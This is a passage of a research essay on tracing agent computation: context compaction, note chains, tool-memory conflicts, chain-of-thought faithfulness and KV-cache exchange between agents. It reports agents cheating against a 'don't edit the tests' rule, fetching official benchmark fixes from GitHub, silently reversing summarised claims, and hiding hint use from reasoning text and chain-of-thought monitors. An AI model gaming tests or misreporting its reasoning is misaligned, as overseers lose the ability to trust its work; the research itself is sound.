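So GPT-5.4 could keep its score while losing most of its rules. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary, so this doesn't prove that losing the rules made agents cheat.

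Real coding sessions show a similar pattern. In 44 sessions between users and Claude Code, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction survived it. The summaries lost only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues, who excluded the main task from their constraints, found a survival rate of 17%. The kind of instruction therefore explains part of the gap between the two studies, but even the worst categories in the Claude Code sessions survived more than 60% of the time. Stronger summarisers may explain some of the remaining difference, and it may also have helped that the constraints were part of the users' work instead of being inserted into an unrelated history.

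Salle and colleagues also argue that compaction fails when an answer depends on nearly every line of the input. They cite the Recursive Language Models tests, where repeated compaction scored near zero on OOLONG-Pairs. But GPT-5 did just as badly there without compaction, on inputs that fit in its window, so this example doesn't show that compaction caused the low score.

When an item is missing from a summary, the analyst therefore also has to check whether a copy exists somewhere the agent can reach and whether the agent went back to it. In the January repair, the `+ 1` survives in the source file whatever the summary contains, but the instruction "Don't edit the tests" survives only if it is in the summary or in a file that the scaffold reloads, as Claude Code does with a project's main instructions.

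### Eight lives and a 300-character note

Agents can't rely on files to pass on something they are still working out. Liu built the hidden-rules games to measure this case. Each of the 56 games, called worlds, is a small program that the agent operates by reading a text screen and typing actions. Each attempt, called a life, ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops the game, or reaches the goal, and it earns from zero to five marks.

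In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and the second completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one other move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. The agent has to discover all of this, including the goal.

Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting positions, so remembering a successful sequence of moves is almost useless in the next life. The rules fit in 300 characters. A test model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives with no information and in 95.8% with a note written by the world's designer. So when an agent fails after reading another agent's note, the main reason is unlikely to be the length limit or the difficulty of the game.

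The main comparison is the one described earlier, between a single agent that keeps its full history for eight lives and a chain of eight agents linked by 300-character notes. The scores are average marks, and those for the chain and the single agent cover lives five to eight:

| Model | No information | Chain | One agent | Designer's note | Life in which the one agent reached the chain's final score |
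|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 3.0 |

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, eight agents in sequence reached about the same level as a single agent after four lives.

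The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu added two conditions so that only one of these changes at each step:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the note sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (*R*) | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |
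| Chain with full-record notes (*C*) | A 300-character note | The records of every life so far |
| Chain with full records (*F*) | The records of all earlier lives | There is no note |
| One agent (*M*) | Everything it has seen and written | There is no note |

With each letter standing for the average score in that condition, the total loss splits into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

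*M* − *F* measures the loss from changing the agent, since both players have the full record of past screens and actions. *F* − *C* measures the loss from compressing that record once, because the player in *C* gets a note instead. *C* − *R* measures the loss from repeated compression, since the notes in *C* and *R* have the same length limit but each note in *R* comes from an earlier note.

Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most. The figures are in marks:

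| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Full-record notes recovered 70 to 82% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-astra, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra. The 82% for gpt-6-astra needs careful interpretation because new agents with the full record did better than the single agent. That gain is subtracted from the total loss, which raises the percentage. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of the combined loss from the two kinds of compression.

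Choosing the worlds with the largest measured losses may also exaggerate the effect, because chance will have inflated some of those measurements. Across all 56 worlds, full-record notes recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks gpt-6.1-sol lost, or 61%, so repeated compression still accounted for most of the loss.

The losses were concentrated in worlds that took several lives to understand. The chain lost 0.03 marks in worlds that gpt-6.1-sol, playing alone, could solve within two lives, and 1.01 marks in worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. Liu's explanation is that a single life may contain an observation that makes sense only alongside one from another life. The writer doesn't know that it matters and leaves it out, so the next agent can't connect the two.

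When a fact was missing from one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes, it appeared in the next one only 14% of the time. A correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time. Liu takes this as a sign that chains carry conclusions well, but with an 11% loss at each step, fewer than half of the correct facts in the first note would stay correct in every note through the eighth.

Liu tried asking the writer to revise the old note, to give evidence, and to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but these changes hardly helped. With more space, gpt-6.1-sol's score on its ten worlds rose from 1.65 marks with 300-character notes to 3.83 with 1,500 characters, but rose no further at 3,000. A coding agent's summary is usually longer than that, so it may lose less than these notes did, though it also has much more to cover.

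Liu recommends storing the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Salle and colleagues tried something similar by saving the full context to a file before each compaction, but this didn't raise scores. In their version, each new summary still came from the compacted context, and the agent had to decide to open the file. Liu's writers could read the whole record because eight short lives fit in a context window. After 15 compactions, a coding agent's record would be far too long to read at once, and the writer would have to search it or summarise it in parts.

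## What happens inside the model, out of the trace's sight

Comparing a history with its summary shows what information the model received, but not how the model used it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) separates the two for agents that answer questions with a water-chemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the agent had computed the wrong value, had never seen the right one, or had seen it and still answered wrongly. Changing how the reports reached the agents barely affected how often they computed the right value, but it affected how often they answered with it. The tool calls and outputs were enough to sort the errors, but when an agent saw the right value and gave another, the error happened inside the model, which the log doesn't record.

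The outer trace still shows what task the model performed internally, which is why Hutchins described the cockpit before describing what happened in the pilots' heads. In the January repair, many internal processes could have led from the failure message and the source line to the `+ 1`. The model may have used knowledge from training that was in none of the traced media, or its written reasoning may misdescribe how it reached the edit. It also went through intermediate states that it never wrote down.

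### Information from the weights

As with the pandas command, a tool output may contain a fact the model already learned in training, in which case the log can't show whether the answer came from the output or the model's weights. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) had models answer the same questions from memory alone and then using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers agreed on 83.6% of the questions, so for most questions a reader could not have identified the source from the answer alone.

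Researchers therefore make the two sources disagree. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked small open models 542 factual questions, first without help and then with a tool output that the researchers had made right or wrong. The figures are percentages of the relevant cases:

| Model | Kept its correct answer against a wrong tool output | Followed a correct tool output when its own answer was wrong | Repeated the tool output when both were wrong |
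|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

The models mostly followed the tool, whether or not it was right. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did only slightly better, keeping its correct answer 21% of the time. Two annotators read 120 responses that gave an incorrect tool's answer and found no mention of a disagreement. Yet in two of the four model families, a probe of the model's internal activity ranked the correct answer near the top while the model wrote the wrong one. A trace would correctly link the tool output to the answer but would not show that the model also had contrary information.

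The label on the information mattered too. When the same wrong value arrived as a retrieved passage instead of a tool output, Qwen repeated it 35 percentage points less often and Llama 11 points less often. The other three models in that comparison showed no clear change.

Larger models also tend to follow what they are given. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions that all five reliably answered correctly on their own, along with a document that supported a wrong answer. On all but one set of questions, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. The false claims in the remaining set were easy to spot. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models noted it more often in their reasoning text than in the answer, while Claude did the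 opposite, so an analyst has to read both.

How often models follow the supplied text over their learned answer varies between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept their learned answer 47% of the time, with one from 2024, in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The 2021 experiment only swapped one name for another in a passage, while the 2024 experiment used fluent false evidence.

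The weights can also change a message that the model only has to pass on. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other, and asked the model to summarize them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with, 32.3 percentage points less often than in those it agreed with.

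Models departed from the source in different ways. On safety-related claims, Claude openly refused to write the summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases after a training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A reversed summary may share nearly all its words with the source, so a tracing method based on similar content would probably link the two with high confidence and miss the reversal. This failure may be rare outside the test documents, which presented each claim as the conclusion of a large study. When the researchers used real posts containing health misinformation, models reported most of them faithfully. Depending on the model and the prompt, 17 to 46% of responses were unfaithful. Most of these softened the claim, and only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed it.

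### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can describe its own methods wrongly, so its reasoning text may not be an accurate account of its work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the model with a more readable network whose units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers work out which features influence which others, then test the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

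They found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other handled only the last digits and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

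The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. A model that writes out each column before answering may well use what it has written. The case shows that a correct answer and a plausible explanation can come from different processes, but not that reasoning text is useless. Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

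### Text the answer needs and text that is true

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning text even if the text doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first can be calculated from all the earlier ones. A program whose only memory is what it writes down needs every number in the list, but the list doesn't state the rule for calculating the next one. The program could also add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, so that its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The calculation would still depend on these notes, even though they would be false if read literally.

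*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts reasoning text as a true explanation only if the answer depends on the text, and the text identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine. The text can leave out individual calculations. Under this standard, a model that follows a hint but presents its answer as the product of careful elimination has given a false account, even if every statement it makes about the subject is correct.

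Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps by changing the model's internal activity at a step so that it represented a different person or thing. If the answer depended on that step, it should change to a specific, predicted alternative. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when the change was made at random positions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on 54.8% of its steps, falling from 68% in two-step problems to 30% in six-step problems. Bhupatiraju also found that the usual test of editing the text and checking the answer tends to overestimate this dependence.

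On easy questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probes could often identify the answer well before the reasoning text revealed it, especially on questions that mainly required recall. Stopping the model once a probe was confident kept accuracy similar while cutting token use by up to 80% on a general-knowledge exam, but only up to 30% on difficult science questions. The reasoning text did reflect some internal changes, though, since the moments when it changed direction occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also detected a large shift.

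To test whether the reasoning text is true, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training had led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time.

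Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. This table gives eight of the models. The first two columns show how often two different judging methods found that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence. The last two come from a simpler search for keywords, and all the figures are percentages:

| Model | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, pattern search and three models as judges | Keyword in reasoning text | Keyword in final answer |
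|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier experiment, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Qwen3.5-27B scored fairly low with one judge and almost perfectly with the other. Rates also varied by type of hint. With Claude as judge, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints telling them they had chosen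 the same answer before. Young ran each question only once per condition, so some models may have switched answers by chance, without any influence from the hint to acknowledge.

The gap between the reasoning text and the final answer is harder to dismiss. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning text contained a keyword for the hint in 93% of cases, but its final answer never did. If a scaffold discards the reasoning text and passes on only the answer, the next agent receives no sign that a hint was involved.

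*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) measured both whether eleven models depended on hints and whether they disclosed them. Some hints required so much work that a model had to write it out to follow them, while others required no writing. For every combination of model and hint type, the model followed the hint without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. The models usually disclosed the hint even when they could have used it silently. The paper warns that training against a monitor could end this disclosure, since nothing forces it.

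These results vary too much to support Levy and colleagues' general conclusion that reasoning text isn't a faithful explanation. In a trace, the text is a representational state, but its account of where the answer came from still needs testing.

### States that never become text

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It never wrote "Texas", but features representing Texas were active. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore fit the definition of a representational state, since they stood for something relevant to the task and the model used them.

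Such a state can last while the model writes other words. The same researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features affected the last word only at the line break, not at other tokens. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

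The plan reaches the end of the line through keys and values. In each of its layers, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to use. This is the only way information can move from one token's position to a later one. The software saves the keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

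With fixed weights, the cache follows from the tokens. If *X* is any fact, *T* the tokens and *K* their cache, the data-processing inequality gives

I(*X*; *K*) ≤ I(*X*; *T*)

As Levy and colleagues point out, deleting the cache therefore loses no information as long as a complete record of the tokens remains, because the model can rebuild the cache by repeating the computation. But recovering the intermediate states from that record requires the weights, so a reader who has only the text up to the line break will not find "rabbit" in it.

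The cache is also far larger than the text. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. In a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), each 128 numbers wide and stored at 16 bits per number, one token's cache entry takes up

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 16 = 2,621,440 bits

The 2 is there because each head has both a key and a value. The entry is about 154,000 times the size of the token. The 200,000 tokens of invoices in route A would fit in about 425 kilobytes, while their cache would need about 66 gigabytes.

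Size here measures storage, not information. The first token's entry contains at most 17 bits of information about the text, however much space it occupies. A later entry depends on every token up to that point, so the thousandth token's entry could contain up to 17,000 bits.

Information can therefore remain in the cache after its source is gone. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples and kept those for the question. Accuracy was 58.4% when the model had never seen the examples, 63.4% when it kept their entries, and 62.3% when their entries were deleted after it had read them. The question's entries preserved about four fifths of the benefit.

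An ordinary scaffold that removes a tool output from the middle of the context avoids this effect, because the software then has to recompute the cache entries for all the text that follows. The effect remains if a system deletes entries directly from the cache without recomputing the later ones. An analyst who sees that the examples are no longer in the context would then wrongly conclude that they can't affect the answer.

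### Agents that exchange caches

When one agent sends another a text message, the receiver has to process the words from the beginning, and the sender's internal states go no further. Some systems now send the cache itself. Fu and colleagues trained a small network, called a fuser, that converts one model's cache and blends it into another's, even when the models differ in size and design. In their main test, Qwen2.5-0.5B helped Qwen3-0.6B answer multiple-choice questions. The figures are percentages correct:

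| Benchmark | Receiver alone | With a text message | With a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 35.5 | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 39.2 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.0 | 49.5 | 54.5 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 32.0 | 35.9 | 41.8 |

On the general-knowledge questions, sending the cache took 0.45 seconds in total, compared with 1.6 seconds for text, mainly because the sender no longer had to write a message of about 80 tokens.

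Most of the advantage over text remained when the sender and receiver were copies of the same model, so much of the improvement may not come from information that only the sender had. Average accuracy was 46.4% when Fu and colleagues used two copies of one model with a trained fuser, compared with 48.0% for two different models and 42.6% for text. The fuser was trained on 500,000 examples, while the text method involved no training. Training the receiver by itself gave 41.5%.

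LatentMAS, the system in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), needs no extra training because all its agents use the same model. An agent reasons by feeding its internal states back into itself without turning them into words, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which continues from it. The paper reports higher accuracy, fewer tokens and faster output than single models and teams that communicate in text. A later design, Agent Primitives, uses cache exchanges to build common patterns such as reviewing and voting. According to *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026), Agent Primitives reached 61.3% accuracy in a baseline test, compared with 51.6% when the agents used natural language.

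The messages grow quickly. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) gives the message from agent *i* as

*M*ᵢ = [*M*ᵢ₋₁ ; KV(*Y*ᵢ)]

where KV(*Y*ᵢ) is the cache from that agent's own prompt and reasoning. Each agent adds its cache to everything it received. In the 80-layer model above, 1,000 positions take up about 330 megabytes, so after five agents with 1,000 positions each the message would be about 1.6 gigabytes.

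Much of the work in 2026 therefore tries to send less. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the inherited context but selects among the newly generated entries, and reports that this largely preserves the accuracy of sending everything. A method described in *KVMARK* (2026) keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes two alternatives to sending a growing cache down a chain. RecursiveMAS passes along only the states from the model's last layer, while in the method the paper proposes, agents work in parallel on separate pieces of text and merge their caches.

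### What a tracer would need

Suppose that one agent runs the January test and hands its cache to a second agent, which edits the file. The log might record that a handoff took place, but no message would contain the 30 or the 31. To trace them, an analyst would need several things that a text log doesn't provide:

- **The cache, or the means to rebuild it.** Rebuilding takes the weights, the complete prompts and the exact software, including any fuser. If the sender reasoned without words, there are no reasoning tokens to start from, so the analyst has to repeat its internal steps from the prompt.
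- **A record of what the system removed or changed on the way.** A list of deleted positions isn't enough to establish what was lost, because the remaining entries may preserve some of the deleted content, as they did in the test with worked examples.
- **Proof that the receiver got what the sender sent.** A checksum is enough for an exact copy. *KVMARK* proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if someone alters the cache.
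- **A way to read it.** A probe can answer a narrow question, such as whether the cache represents an expected count of 31. Other tools translate internal states into sentences, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that their training rewards text from which the state can be reconstructed, and doesn't require a true account of what the model was doing.

Even a correct reading of the cache would show only that the number was available to the second agent. Without reading the cache, the analyst can test whether the edit depended on the number by repeating the counterfactual rerun with 32 as the expected value, this time giving the resulting cache to the second agent.

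## What a trace shows about where the computation happens

To conclude from a trace that some of an agent's computation happens outside the model, an analyst needs three premises:

1. Computation is the creation, transformation and propagation of representational states.
2. In some runs, transformations that the answer depends on happen outside the model.
3. A computation happens where its transformations happen.

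If all three are true, the computation in those runs, as Hutchins defines computation, doesn't happen in the model alone. According to Blomberg, Hutchins thought symbol manipulation was a literal description of what a navigation team does, but only a metaphor when cognitive scientists applied it to an individual mind. An agent scaffold is an even clearer case of literal symbol manipulation, since its programs manipulate symbols by rules that anyone can read.

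The conclusion leaves open how much of the computation happens outside the model and whether any of that outside computation counts as cognition.

### Copying a file and delivering a letter

Hutchins's definition of computation is too broad if read literally. A program that copies `invoices.csv` to another disk propagates representational states, and so does a postal worker who delivers a printout of the file, but few people would say that either had computed anything.

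Gualtiero Piccinini tries to draw the line elsewhere in *Physical Computation* (2015). On his mechanistic account, a system computes if its function is to manipulate states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of or what they represent. The postal worker doesn't compute with the contents of the letter, because the delivery is the same whatever the letter says. A machine that sorts mail by postcode computes with the address but not the message. Copying is a harder case, because a copying program responds to every byte and "output whatever came in" is a rule. A strict reader could therefore say that the program computes the identity function.

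Hutchins can reasonably reply that his definition applies to whole sequences. The ship's telephone only carries digits, but the fix cycle turns several bearings into a position, and no single step does that. However, this reply doesn't show which steps did the computing, and the argument about where the computation happens depends on that.

An analyst can tell a transformation from a relay by imagining the step replaced with one that passes its input on unchanged. If no other part of the system would have extra work to do, the step is a relay. The telephone is a relay by this test. The hoey performs a transformation, because a plotter with only the digits 120 would need another way to construct the angle. Python's addition of the 412 invoice amounts is also a transformation, because without it something else would have to add them up.

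The argument can then rest on transformation alone. Piccinini and Hutchins would both call the addition a computation, though for different reasons, since only Hutchins's definition requires the numbers to stand for something.

### Outside steps that only store or relay

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the steps outside the model mostly relay data. That is true of route A in the invoice example, where the file and the file reader supply the rows as text and the model does every transformation after that, including the addition. A trace can include a dozen files and messages and still have this pattern.

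An outside step can also supply an answer that somebody worked out long before the run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that programmers have already solved. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' web access. If an agent submits a fix it downloaded, the computation that produced the fix happened outside the model and before the run began.

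A proof about tools has a similar gap. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare two systems that contain the same model, only one of which has a tool. The task requires the value of *H*(*x*), where *H* assigns a random string of *m* bits to each input. With the tool, the model can ask for the string. Without it, the model has to guess, so for any complete solution *y*

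P(*y* without the tool) = P(*y* with the tool) × 2^−*m*

For a 20-bit string, that makes success about a million times less likely. The proof shows that some solutions depend on something outside the model, but it doesn't show that the outside part transformed anything. A stored table of random strings would give the same result as a program that calculated them, and Lin and Xu extend the argument to search engines and databases.

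The second argument is more helpful. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model that did the checks in text would have to write something for every number. If the log contains only the short program and the right answer, the interpreter probably did the checking, unless the model knew a shortcut or remembered the answer, which is a real possibility in competition mathematics.

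The analyst can test a single run with a counterfactual rerun. In route B, the model writes a program and Python adds the amounts. Suppose the analyst adds $100 to one overdue invoice that isn't among the five rows shown to the model. The model should write the same program, but Python's total will rise by $100. If the total in the agent's message also rises by $100, the answer depended on addition done outside the model.

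### The same model with and without an interpreter

The rerun shows that Python contributed to one answer, but it doesn't show how well the agent would have done without it. Several researchers have tested this by removing the interpreter, the program that runs the model's code.

*Chain of Methodologies* (2025) describes a system that prompts a model to combine methods such as analysis, coding and checking. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on hard questions that involve looking up facts:

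| Condition | AIME, % correct | Lookup questions, score |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes code and an interpreter runs it | 25.4 | 0.42 |
| The model writes no code | 23.3 | 0.38 |
| The model writes code and guesses the output | 14.1 | 0.25 |

Removing the interpreter lowered the AIME score by 11.3 points, but removing the whole coding step lowered it by only 2.1. Most of the loss therefore came from the model writing programs and then relying on made-up results. Removing a part can reduce performance by much more than the part contributed if the rest of the system still works as though the part were there.

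In *SolidCoder* (2026), GPT-4o wrote solutions to programming competition problems, and a sandbox ran them to look for errors. When the model had to trace its programs in text instead, its success rate fell by 7.9 points to 69.1%. The sandbox helped, but most of the solutions didn't need it.

Lin and Xu measured a bigger difference on 512 very hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B answered 51.3% correctly in a single attempt with an interpreter and 35.9% without one. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 82.0% at least once with the interpreter and 68.4% without. However, the version with the interpreter had also been trained with it by reinforcement learning, so the two versions had different weights. Unlike the proof, the experiment can't separate the effect of the interpreter from that of the training.

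*E-Bench* (2026) ran the same models on business tasks with and without a tool for running code, and grouped the tasks by whether a model used the tool when it was available. On tasks where a model always used it, having the tool greatly reduced the number of other tool calls and often raised accuracy. On tasks where a model never used it, results with and without the tool were nearly identical for the three models with enough tasks to compare. This suggests that running code made the difference, rather than just having the tool available. But models without the tool could still call other programs, so removing it didn't move all the computation into the model.

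### Three senses of "where"

It seems obvious that a computation happens where its transformations happen, but "where" can refer to three things: where the information is stored, where it changes, and where something chooses how to change it. The two invoice routes give these answers:

| Question | Route A: the model reads the rows | Route B: the model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the company's invoices stored? | The file | The file |
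| Where do the amounts become a total? | The model | Python |
| Where does the choice of method happen? | The model | The model |

In route B, the file may be on the company's disk, while Python runs in a rented container and the model runs on its developer's servers, possibly in three different cities.

The model chooses which invoices to add and Python adds them, and an analyst can change one step without the other. Adding $100 to an invoice the model hasn't seen changes the total but not the program. If the user asks for invoices more than 60 days overdue instead of 90, the model should write a different date, while Python adds numbers exactly as before. A critic could say that only the choice matters, since Python seems to be the model's calculator and we say that an accountant who uses a calculator worked out the tax, but the choice and the addition would still be separate steps.

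The model turns a request into a program, which may well be the harder part, and Python turns rows into a total. Getting from the request to the final answer takes both transformations, so the computation has no single location. The conclusion requires only that one necessary transformation happen outside the model, as the Python step does.

If a computation happened wherever the choices about how to do it were made, much of this one would have happened before the run began, which the critic might not want to accept. The user chose the 90-day limit, the developers of pandas decided how its `sum` function treats an empty field, and the scaffold's developers decided to give the model an interpreter. An analyst can avoid this result by counting only choices made during the run, but then the computation happens in the model on both routes, and the test no longer distinguishes them.

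A trace can show where one transformation happened without showing where the others did. In the January repair, the test runner certainly did some of the computation, but the log can't show everything the model did.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers have also kept the model fixed and changed the whole scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It argues that such a score should be attributed to the model and the scaffold together. The 9.5-point difference doesn't by itself show how much of the work Claude Code's scaffold did.

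Liu and Han first asked whether such differences are larger than those between two runs of the same agent. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model a command line and never compacts its context. They also reran many of the combinations unchanged.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same agent. No scaffold did best with every model. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 tasks, where eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than five points.

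A few differences were clearly larger than that. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

Other comparisons from 2026 also disagree about how much the scaffold matters. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same ranking in every scaffold, and their best scores from three attempts changed by at most 0.035. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

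None of this shows where the computation happens. All three of Liu and Han's scaffolds let the model run programs on the same code. If a test runner does part of the computation, it can do so in every scaffold, so swapping scaffolds won't reveal its contribution.

A large difference in scores can also have causes unrelated to outside computation. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen coincided with responses that hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue those responses. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. To find out whether an answer depended on outside computation, researchers have to remove or change the outside transformation itself, as the interpreter experiments did.

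### Why shares of credit need not add up

It is tempting to ask what percentage of an agent's success comes from the model and what percentage from the scaffold. Often there is no such percentage. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. These are four of the average scores:

| Model | Goose | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 | 65.1 |
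| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Replacing Qwen in Goose with GLM in OpenCode raises the score by 43.6 points. Changing the model first adds 44.0 points, and changing the scaffold then subtracts 0.4. In the opposite order, the scaffold change adds 39.2 points and the model change adds only 4.4.

Either change fixes most of the same problem, so whichever comes first gets nearly all the credit. The gains from making each change alone add up to 83.2 points, almost twice the actual improvement from making both. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns 24.2 points to the model and 19.4 to the scaffold. These shares don't describe anything that happened in a run, though they may be a fair way to divide the credit.

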